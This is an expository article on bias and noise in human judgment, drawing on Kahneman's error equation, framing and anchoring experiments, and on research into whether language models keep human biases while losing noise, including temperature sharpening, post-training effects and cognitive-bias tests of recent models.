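# Do Language Models Inherit Human Biases and Average Away Human Noise?

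## Bias, noise and the claim about language models

Error in judgment has two components, bias and noise. Bias is error in the same direction across judges, which makes their average too high or too low. Noise is scatter in the judgments, as when doctors reach different diagnoses from the same scan, or one doctor reaches a different diagnosis on a different day. Psychologists developed the distinction to describe human judgment, and it is now also applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from an enormous body of mostly human writing. Companies and researchers use them in place of people to rate, forecast and answer survey questions. A common view is that a model keeps human bias but loses human noise, because its training blends the writing of millions of people.

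Most of the vocabulary comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, describes imaginary teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each firing one shot. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and an onlooker could guess where a sixth would go. A noisy team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, and nobody could guess where the next would go. If someone wiped the bull's-eye off the target, the bias would become invisible, but the scatter would be just as easy to measure.

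### The error equation

Kahneman gave the shortest definition to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: bias is the average of error, and noise is its variability. The two combine in what the book calls the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the true value of something is 100 and five people estimate it.

| Judgment | Error | Squared error | Distance from the group's average | Squared distance |
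|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 16 | −6 | 36 |
| 116 | 16 | 256 | 6 | 36 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 | −2 | 4 | −12 | 144 |
| 122 | 22 | 484 | 12 | 144 |
| Average: 110 | 10 | 172 | 0 | 72 |

The bias is 10. The noise² is the variance of the judgments, 72, so the noise (their standard deviation) is about 8.5. The mean squared error is bias² + noise² = 100 + 72 = 172. This equation holds for any set of judgments because each person's error is the bias plus that person's difference from the group's average. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the difference squared, and twice the bias times the difference. The differences add up to zero, so the last term averages to zero over the group.

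Kahneman called the equation both trivial and very important. It weights bias and noise equally, so a given cut in noise² improves accuracy by the same amount whether the bias is large or small. It also shows why noise is hard to notice. Noise is a property of a set of judgments, so nobody can identify it in a single one. The person who answered 98 came closest to the truth only because a large personal deviation happened to offset the group's bias.

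### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book defines noise as *unwanted* variability in judgments that ought to agree. This excludes differences of taste, since two film critics don't need to like the same films. The book's standard example of noise is criminal sentencing. In one study, 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for the same 16 invented cases, and they unanimously recommended prison in only three. For one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

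Judges can differ in more than one way. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary on the book for cancer specialists, summarise the division:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one oncologist consistently draws larger outlines around tumours than a colleague does. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges react to particular cases, such as one type of tumour.

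In a simple example, Judge A gives three years for a fraud and five for an assault, while Judge B gives seven and five. A averages four years and B six, so each is one year from their joint average of five, and the level noise² is 1. If the judges differed only in general severity, B would be two years harsher on both crimes. But B is four years harsher on the fraud and no harsher on the assault, so each sentence is one year away from the sentence expected from general severity alone. The pattern noise² is therefore also 1. The two add up to 2, which is the average of the variances in the sentences for the fraud (4) and the assault (0).

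Judge A might also have given the fraud four years on another morning. This variation within one judge, from tiredness, time pressure or mood, is called occasion noise. When each judge sentences each case only once, it can't be distinguished from a lasting quirk, and Wahid and colleagues, following the book, count it as part of pattern noise. The book's tentative view is that lasting quirks (stable pattern noise) usually make up the largest part of total noise and occasion noise often only a small part, though in asylum decisions most of the noise is almost certainly level noise.

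*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels, hiring pipelines and other chains of judges, uses the words differently. It applies "bias" to everything that stays with a judge and "noise" only to what changes from one judgment to the next. Judge B's harshness would be a bias under this definition, but *Noise* classes it as level noise, because a defendant who had been assigned a different judge would have faced a different error.

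The best-known measurement of noise comes from an insurance company. Kahneman gave its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, the same invented customers and asked each underwriter for a premium in dollars. Noise was defined as the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two. The company's executives mostly expected about 10%, and Kahneman told Frueh in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment* that he heard the same number from people in other lines of work. The median difference was 55%, which is about the gap between quotes of $8,000 and $14,000 for the same customer.

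Kahneman was struck by the size of the disagreement and equally by the company's ignorance of it. The audit measured noise without needing to know the correct premium, so it could not show whether the underwriters as a group charged too much or too little. To separate lasting disagreements from passing moods, an audit has to ask the same person about the same case at least twice.

### The other meaning of bias

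In the error equation, a bias is a number, the average error. Psychologists also use the word for a mechanism in the mind, as in "cognitive bias", where something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question, systematically affects judgment. Bias in one sense occurs without bias in the other more often than one might expect.

Anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand, can produce bias or noise, depending on which numbers people see. Suppose a house is worth 100 (in thousands of dollars), four appraisers would each value it correctly if they saw no number first, and any number they do see pulls their estimate a fifth of the way towards it. If all four see an asking price of 150, they all answer 110, so the bias is 10 and there is no noise. If two see 150 and two see 50, the answers are 110, 110, 90 and 90, so the bias is zero and the noise is 10. The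 anchoring effect is the same in both cases, and so is the mean squared error, at 100. But averaging the four answers removes the error entirely in the second case and doesn't reduce it at all in the first.

Wahid and colleagues state the general rule that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias when people share it broadly and to noise when it shows up differently in different people. So knowing that people are prone to anchoring is not enough to tell whether a crowd's average will be off. Everyone can share a susceptibility while the errors it produces cancel, so someone who asks what a language model has inherited from people has to decide whether they mean the susceptibility or the errors.

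Noise can also produce bias. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review models in which the brain handles quantities imprecisely and compensates in a roughly Bayesian way, by leaning on what it already expected. Someone with only a vague impression of an unusually large quantity does well to guess something closer to the usual size, even though such guesses are too low on average. On this account, some well-known biases are a reasonable response to noise in the brain. Averaging many people's answers would remove the random scatter but leave such a bias unchanged.

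### Two experiments on people

Two human experiments give the claim about language models something definite to be right or wrong about, one on framing and one on anchoring.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three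 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved matters a little less to people than the one before, so saving 200 for sure feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also matters a little less, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The wording determines whether people count from everyone dead or from everyone alive. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

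Either programme is a defensible choice, so this problem has no true value and the error equation does not apply to the answers themselves. The shift of 50 percentage points between two descriptions of the same facts is hard to defend, so the size of that shift is the quantity to measure in a model.

For anchoring, the corresponding quantity comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor in sight. Jacowitz and Kahneman then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, so that "low" and "high" would mean the same thing from one question to the next. Other participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors, and then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how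 far the anchors were apart:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved by the full distance between the anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, compared with 800 in the calibration group. The index is therefore 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62.

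The anchoring effect is well established in people when the number comes as part of the question, but not when the number is obviously meaningless. In the first Many Labs project, which reran well-known psychology experiments on a large international sample, Klein and colleagues (2014) found the effect for all four quantities they tried. People who had read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet gave a mean estimate of 11,800 feet, and people who had read that it is lower than 45,500 feet gave 34,500. These anchors were true, however, so participants might reasonably have taken them as hints. The evidence is weaker for numbers that are plainly random. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that students whose social security numbers ended in higher two-digit numbers bid more for wine and keyboards. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) used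 dice rolls as anchors and found no effect on the prices at which people would sell.

### From people to language models

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The model can then continue a document in the manner of those it learned from. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of well-followed instructions, people's ratings of its answers and rewards for success at tasks. Either stage could introduce a bias or remove one. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) ask companies to give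 researchers copies of their models from successive stages, because outsiders who see only the finished model can hardly tell which stage introduced or removed a bias.

A third influence is how the software chooses tokens when someone uses the model. At each step, the model computes a list of probabilities, and the software draws the next token from that list. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. Each is raised to the power of one over the temperature, then all are rescaled to add up to one. If three possible answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2% at temperature 0.5. Close to zero, the most likely answer is drawn nearly every time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared the forecasts of three models, used a temperature of 0.1 for this reason. A user can thus make a model repeat itself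 by lowering the temperature, without changing anything it has learned, and a model that gives the same answer ten times in a row may still have assigned considerable probability to others.

Kahneman had made a related argument about algorithms in general. He told Frueh in 2022 that they are noise-free, because an algorithm given the same problem twice returns the same answer, and that any biases they have come from people. His example was a system that predicts crime from arrest records and so reproduces the racial bias in those arrests. The claim about noise fits a fixed formula better than a program that picks its words at random. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, says the book's discussion of algorithms and AI lacks depth compared with the rest of it.

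The version of the claim specific to language models is based on training, not on repeatability. A forum post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, argues for it using a weight-guessing contest. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair, and their median, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true 1,198. The post reasons that the individual errors were random and cancelled out, so a model trained on a large data set should likewise be limited by the wisdom of the crowd, not by that of its individual members. One reader replied that this works only to the extent that noise is what limits people, and that it was unclear why bias could not be the main limit.

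Other papers weigh bias and noise differently. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, say that algorithms have no noise and are often free of cognitive biases as well. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares how well people and models predict the judgments of members of a social group. It acknowledges that models introduce distortions but describes their errors as more stable than people's and easier to correct. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They read the evidence as showing that models have acquired human biases, exaggerate many of them and add some of their own.

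The common claim sits between these positions. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. People's errors are partly shared and partly idiosyncratic.
2. Training on text averages over the people who wrote it.
3. So the shared errors stay in the model, and the idiosyncratic ones cancel.
4. So a model is a less noisy but equally biased proxy for people, a proxy being a model whose answers someone uses in place of people's own.

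If the argument is right, a model would answer 110 every time in the example of five estimates of a true value of 100. Its squared error would be 100, compared with an average of 172 for a person picked at random from the five. On the Mississippi question, the model's anchoring index would be about 0.62, and its answers would be less spread out around each median than people's.

The disease problem is more awkward for the argument because people choose between two options, so disagreement can only fall if the percentages move towards 0 or 100. A model that always gave the majority's answer would always take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and never when they are described as deaths. The framing effect would grow from 50 points to 100. For such choices, a proxy cannot be both free of noise and exactly as biased as people are, so the argument should define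 "equally biased" more carefully.

The premise that human error is partly shared and partly idiosyncratic has good support. The underwriters show how large the idiosyncratic part can be, and the disease problem shows a whole population shifting together. The argument depends much more on the premise that training averages over authors, but learning to predict what each of many people would write is not obviously the same as computing their mean. The step to an equally biased proxy also assumes that post-training and the choice of temperature leave the biases as large as they are in humans.

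## What averaging removes, and whether training on text averages

People often claim that a language model is an average of the people who wrote its training text. Psychologists found something similar on a small scale in 1970, when simple equations fitted to individual clinicians' judgments were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves. The equations kept what the clinicians knew and removed some of their noise. A language model learns differently, which matters for the claim that it averages its writers.

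### Equations that beat the judges they copy

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated every patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Each profile had 11 scores, and every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses, so each equation was based only on how the psychologist rated patients and not on whether those ratings were correct.

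The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the equations' predictions averaged 0.31. In 86% of cases, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians have good and bad days. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead them to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and this variation can only make them less accurate. An equation always gives the same profile the same score. But it also drops anything a weighted sum can't express, such as a rule that one score matters only when another is low. The equation's advantage is therefore a gain minus a loss:

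advantage = G × R<sub>e</sub> × (1 − R<sub>s</sub>) − C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46 in Goldberg's data). G is the correlation between that sum and the psychologist's equation (0.68 on average). R<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between that equation and the psychologist's ratings (0.77). C is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses that the best sum doesn't explain and the part of the ratings that the psychologist's equation doesn't explain (0.08). With these numbers, consistency adds about 0.07 and the lost insight subtracts about 0.05, for a net advantage of roughly 0.03.

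Later reviews found the same pattern, also with modest gains. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled 249 judgment tasks from about five decades of research. In the working-paper version, which counts 259 tasks, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, against 0.64 for the equations. The equations' advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated these figures by assuming perfect consistency, and they caution that a proper test would try the equations on new cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out tasks in which the judges could learn from feedback. The equations did better in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average (0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts).

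Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The mean rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical equation. Fitting an equation to this mean did not help (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that an equation removes. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will reproduce it. The idea that a model keeps common errors and loses personal ones therefore dates back to at least 1965, and it holds for these equations.

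The equations average because they are fitted by least squares, which penalises the squared distance between each prediction and the actual rating. The average of the ratings gives the smallest total penalty. If a psychologist rates two identical profiles 4 and 8, the best single prediction is 6, a rating the psychologist never gave.

### What an average cannot remove

Suppose k judges estimate the same thing, each judge's error varies around a common average with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

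σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Squaring the sum of the k errors gives k terms that contribute σ² each and k(k − 1) cross terms that contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by k² gives the formula. The table shows how much of a single judge's variance remains after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 1 judge | 4 judges | 12 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
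| 0.3 | 100% | 48% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 93% | 91% | 90% |

Averaging more judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. The bias term in the error equation, which is the error common to everyone, adds to this variance and does not shrink with more judges.

Arbuzov gives the example of a panel of twelve judges with the same training. Their lasting preferences, which Arbuzov calls biases, have a correlation of 0.9, while their moment-to-moment noise is independent. Averaging the twelve reduces the variance from their preferences only as much as averaging 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent judges would. But it cuts the standard deviation of their noise to 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29, of one judge's. A second panel of the same kind would give nearly the same verdict, and an observer could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

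The same arithmetic explains why asking one person twice helps so little. Arbuzov cites an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which 428 people each made two guesses. Averaging a person's two guesses was as good as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people when the second guess came immediately, and 1.32 when it came three weeks later. Any error that stays with the person is the same in both guesses, so only averaging with other people's guesses can remove it. Arbuzov calculates that the part that changed between guesses made up at least 20% of a person's own error when the second guess was immediate and at least 49% after three weeks.

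For a language model, k is the number of authors. With millions of them, (1 − ρ)/k is practically zero, so only the shared part of the error remains. Authors read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and copy from one another, so ρ is unlikely to be zero. If training did average over authors, the model would therefore keep the shared errors and lose the idiosyncratic ones, as claimed.

### Training reproduces the mixture

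Next-word training uses a different penalty from least squares. For each word, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that, after a certain question, 70% of authors write "yes" and 30% write "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever "no" comes up. The average penalty is lowest at exactly 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model to match how often people give each answer rather than settle on the majority's answer.

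Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Transcendence* to study when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In their idealised setting, one of several experts, chosen at random, answers each question, and the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern. The trained model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. If 10% of the answers to a question contain a certain mistake, the model makes that mistake 10% of the time.

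Averaging probabilities is different from averaging answers. A model that has perfectly learned the mixture of five estimates from the first section gives each number a fifth of the time. Its mean squared error is therefore 172, the same as a randomly chosen person's, rather than the 100 expected under the common claim. Similarly, a model trained on the guesses at Galton's fair would produce a guess like one fairgoer's rather than the median of all the guesses.

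The model still contains the information needed for an average, and a user can extract it by asking repeatedly and averaging the replies. With n independent draws from the five estimates, the expected squared error is 100 + 72/n, or about 107 for ten draws. In this ideal case, each draw improves the average as much as asking another person would, unlike a second guess from the same human. But the user is doing the averaging, and it doesn't remove the bias of 10.

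Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that for any set of experts and any test, at least one expert does as well as the model or better. This is because a model that copies the mixture gets the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. In this setting, then, training doesn't average away the experts' individual errors.

### Low temperature as a vote

Something close to the claim is true at low temperatures. Near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the highest probability in the mixture, which amounts to a vote among the experts. By Proposition 2, if this answer earns more on average than the best expert does, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold. The converse also holds.

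Proposition 3 covers a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are five options and the expert picks at random 60% of the time. The expert then gives the right answer 52% of the time (40% from knowledge and 12% by luck) and each wrong answer 12% of the time. At temperature 1, the model is also right 52% of the time. Near temperature zero, it is almost always right. Goldberg's equations made the same improvement by removing one person's inconsistency.

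A vote can give the right answer even when each expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts are each right 45% of the time, and when wrong, one guesses too high and the other too low. In the mixture, the right answer has 45% and each error 27.5%, so the right answer wins. If both guess too high when wrong, the error wins with 55%, and lowering the temperature to zero takes the model from being wrong 55% of the time to always being wrong.

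For numerical estimates, a vote still differs from an average. The most likely answer is the most common one, which may be a round number that many people happen to pick and can lie far from the mean or median. The five estimates above are equally common, so a vote can't choose between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

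The improvement came largely from a small number of positions. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

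Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player with added noise, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In terms of the error equation, shared weaknesses would limit the stronger group more than scattered blunders do. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, though they could measure it only in positions that occur often, mainly in openings and endgames. There were also only three models, and all three may have reached the limit of what a small network can do from a list of moves. The results support the point about temperature better than the explanation of the third model's failure.

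They also tested several pretrained language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved those answers too. Voting works best on questions like these, which have one right answer and many possible wrong ones.

### When authors write about what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. But real authors choose their subjects, so lawyers write more about law than dentists do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and find another way for a model to outperform its sources, which in principle works at temperature 1.

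Imagine a lawyer who is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor with the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If they write equally often on both subjects, a model that copies the mixture also scores 60%. If three-quarters of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the model scores 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%, more than either author. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts and no change of temperature, the model can beat both only if

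average of [(score of a − score of b) × (share of text from a − share of text from b)] > 0

where the average runs over the test questions. Put simply, people must tend to write more where they are more often right. In the example, the lawyer leads by 60 points and writes 50 points more of the text on legal questions, and the doctor does the same on medical ones, so the product is positive for both.

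Training text represents people in proportion to how much they write, so a well-informed minority that writes most of the text on a subject can outweigh everyone else. If most people share a misconception about contract law, for example, a vote among everyone would repeat it, but a model trained on text written mainly by lawyers might not.

Abreu and colleagues tested both routes using invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 on the paragraphs. In one experiment, each expert made independent mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly near temperature zero, because the experts' correct answers agreed with one another, while their mistakes varied.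 At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfect, and it was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

In a third experiment, each question required two facts that no single expert knew together. A somewhat larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, got 34% of the questions right, compared with 20% for a guessing rule based on which words occur together. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. A model can therefore sometimes reach conclusions that appear nowhere in its training text, which is neither copying nor averaging.

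In these simulations, the researchers decided how much the experts knew and how far they strayed from their subjects. On the web, people who are wrong about a subject often write a lot about it. Learning from experts also requires that someone gets the question right. It could help with a misconception about contract law, but it offers less protection against the framing effect, which physicians and university faculty also showed.

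### What sharpening does to a framing effect

Sharpening is any step that moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely, and the simplest way to do it is to lower the temperature. Suppose a model answers the disease problem with a single letter and has learned people's choices exactly, so it picks the certain option 72% of the time when outcomes are described as lives saved and 22% of the time when they are described as deaths. At temperature 0.5, the first figure rises to 0.72² ÷ (0.72² + 0.28²), or 86.9%, and the second falls to 0.22² ÷ (0.22² + 0.78²), or 7.4%.

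| Temperature | Certain option, lives saved | Certain option, deaths | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 7.4% | 79.5 points |
| 0.25 | 97.8% | 0.6% | 97.1 points |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The model's answers to each wording become more consistent at each step down the table, while the framing effect doubles from top to bottom. Testing the model by asking one version of the question many times would show the gain in consistency but miss the larger framing effect.

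Sharpening can also erase a bias. Suppose that in another problem 80% of people choose the certain option under either wording, 10% never choose it, and the last 10% choose it only when the outcomes are described as gains. The certain option's share is then 90% under the gain wording and 80% under the other, a framing effect of 10 points. At temperature 0.5 the effect is under 5 points, and as the temperature approaches zero it disappears, because the certain option is chosen almost every time under both wordings.

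Roughly speaking, sharpening enlarges biases that most people share and removes those of a minority, but the exact condition is whether the change of wording alters which answer is the most common. A minority's bias can therefore grow if the population is almost evenly divided. If 55% of people chose an answer under one wording and 45% chose it under the other, a tenth of the population could account for the whole effect, and sharpening would still increase it from 10 points to 20 at temperature 0.5 and to 100 near zero.

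False beliefs follow the same rule. A misconception that 30% of authors hold appears in 30% of a faithful model's answers at temperature 1, about 16% at temperature 0.5, and almost none near zero. At the same temperatures, one that 60% hold rises from 60% to 69% and then to 100%. For questions like these, the common claim describes a sharpened model fairly well, except that the shared errors become more frequent.

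The calculation applies most directly to one-letter answers. In a longer reply, lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most likely next word more strongly at each step, but the most likely first word may not lead to the most likely conclusion. The effect on the final answer can therefore differ from the one in the table.

### Post-training sharpens too

A user can set the temperature to 1 and still get sharpened answers, because post-training changes the probabilities themselves. In a common form of training on people's ratings, developers reward the model for highly rated answers and penalise it for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The best solution to this trade-off is

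new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>rating/β</sup>

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. If every answer received the same rating, nothing would change. But suppose raters prefer text that seems familiar and typical, apart from its quality. Text is typical, roughly, when the pretrained model finds it likely, so this preference can be written as an extra α × log(old probability) in the rating. Substituting it gives

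new probability ∝ (old probability)<sup>1 + α/β</sup> × e<sup>quality/β</sup>

Raising the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β has the same effect as setting the temperature to 1 ÷ (1 + α/β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5. If the options are also of equal quality, the 72% and 22% in the disease problem become 87% and 7% before the user changes any setting. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes the lack of variety in chatbots' answers to raters' preference for typical text, which acts like a lower temperature.

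This happens even if the raters don't share the bias, as long as they prefer typical answers, because training then strengthens whatever was typical under each wording. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) gives the raters' preferences more influence and so increases the sharpening.

There is some evidence that finished models lose variety. Arbuzov cites Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), who asked models to play a crowd of people making estimates and found that larger post-trained models gave the exact answer with no spread. A faithful copy of the mixture would be unlikely to do this, since real crowds disagree. The result doesn't show how much of the change came from raters' tastes and how much from training the models to be correct.

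Ratings of quality can work against sharpening. Suppose raters' preference for the certain option multiplies its odds by ten under both descriptions of the disease problem. If the raters have no preference for typical text, the option's share rises from 72% to 96% when the outcomes are lives saved and from 22% to 74% when they are deaths. The framing effect shrinks from 50 points to about 22. If the raters also like typical text and α equals β, the shares are about 99% and 44%, and the effect is 54 points, slightly larger than the original. The same stage of training can enlarge or reduce a human bias, depending on what the raters reward.

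## Anchoring and framing in language models

Only an experiment can show how training has affected a human bias in a particular model. Researchers usually give the model two versions of a question that differ in something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number or a choice of words, and compare the answers. Anchoring and framing effects can be as strong as in people, stronger, absent or reversed, depending on the model, the task and the wording.

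### Paired prompts and the signed score

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a battery of 30,000 paired tests covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company decides how much to allocate to promoting a new service on social media. The control version offers 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds only a preceding question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Malberg and colleagues ran the battery on 20 models, all now at least two years old, and found each bias in at least some of them.

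Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns such pairs into a signed score:

s = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) ÷ (n − 1)

The answers are option numbers, and n is the number of options. The sign k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction seen in people. If a model picks option 5 on average without the number 87 and option 7 with it, the score is 2 ÷ 10, or +0.2. A score of +1 or −1 means the answer moved the whole length of the scale.

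The sign matters because a model can differ from humans in several ways. The table shows four hypothetical models answering the disease problem, in which framing shifted the choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students by 50 percentage points.

| Certain option, lives saved | Certain option, deaths | Framing effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 22% | +50 points | Present, at human size |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | Absent |
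| 40% | 70% | −30 points | Reversed |
| 98% | 10% | +88 points | Larger than in people |

Researchers might call all of these models biased except the one with no effect, but the differences matter to someone who uses a model as a proxy. Subtracting the usual human effect of 50 points would correct the model with a human-sized bias, but it would create a 50-point error in the model with no effect and change the reversed effect from −30 to −80. The common claim predicts an effect of human size, or a larger one if the model's answers are sharpened, but not an absent or reversed effect.

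### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan used the score to test whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are less biased than ordinary ones. They might be, because on the dual-process account in psychology, biases come from fast, intuitive thinking, and slower deliberation can correct them.

Kraishan took 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' battery, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from four developers. The study compared reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. It also compared GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. Kraishan varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens and collected ten answers to every prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 12,350 calls.

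| Bias | What it means in people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number seen beforehand | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choices depend on how the options are described | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | Judgments favour what one already believes | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
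| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps a failing project going | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Things that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as it shifts people's, and it did so in all seven models, with average scores from +0.11 to +0.20. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a score of +0.163 is a shift of 16.3 percentage points. Unlike the anchoring index in the first section, Kraishan's score does not divide the shift by the distance to the anchor. If a model would have chosen 50% without an anchor and the anchor was 87%, a shift of 16.3 points would cover 0.44 of that distance. Kraishan tested only models, so the result cannot show whether anchors affect them more or less than they affect people.

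The models showed a reversed framing effect of about a third of the answer scale, which was statistically reliable despite the small number of tests. The averages for loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were also negative in every model, but with only five tests per bias, Kraishan could not rule out that these reversals depended on the particular tests. Kraishan suggests that developers may have overcorrected by training models too heavily towards "rational" answers. On the loss-aversion items, for example, a model that simply maximised expected value would score negative.

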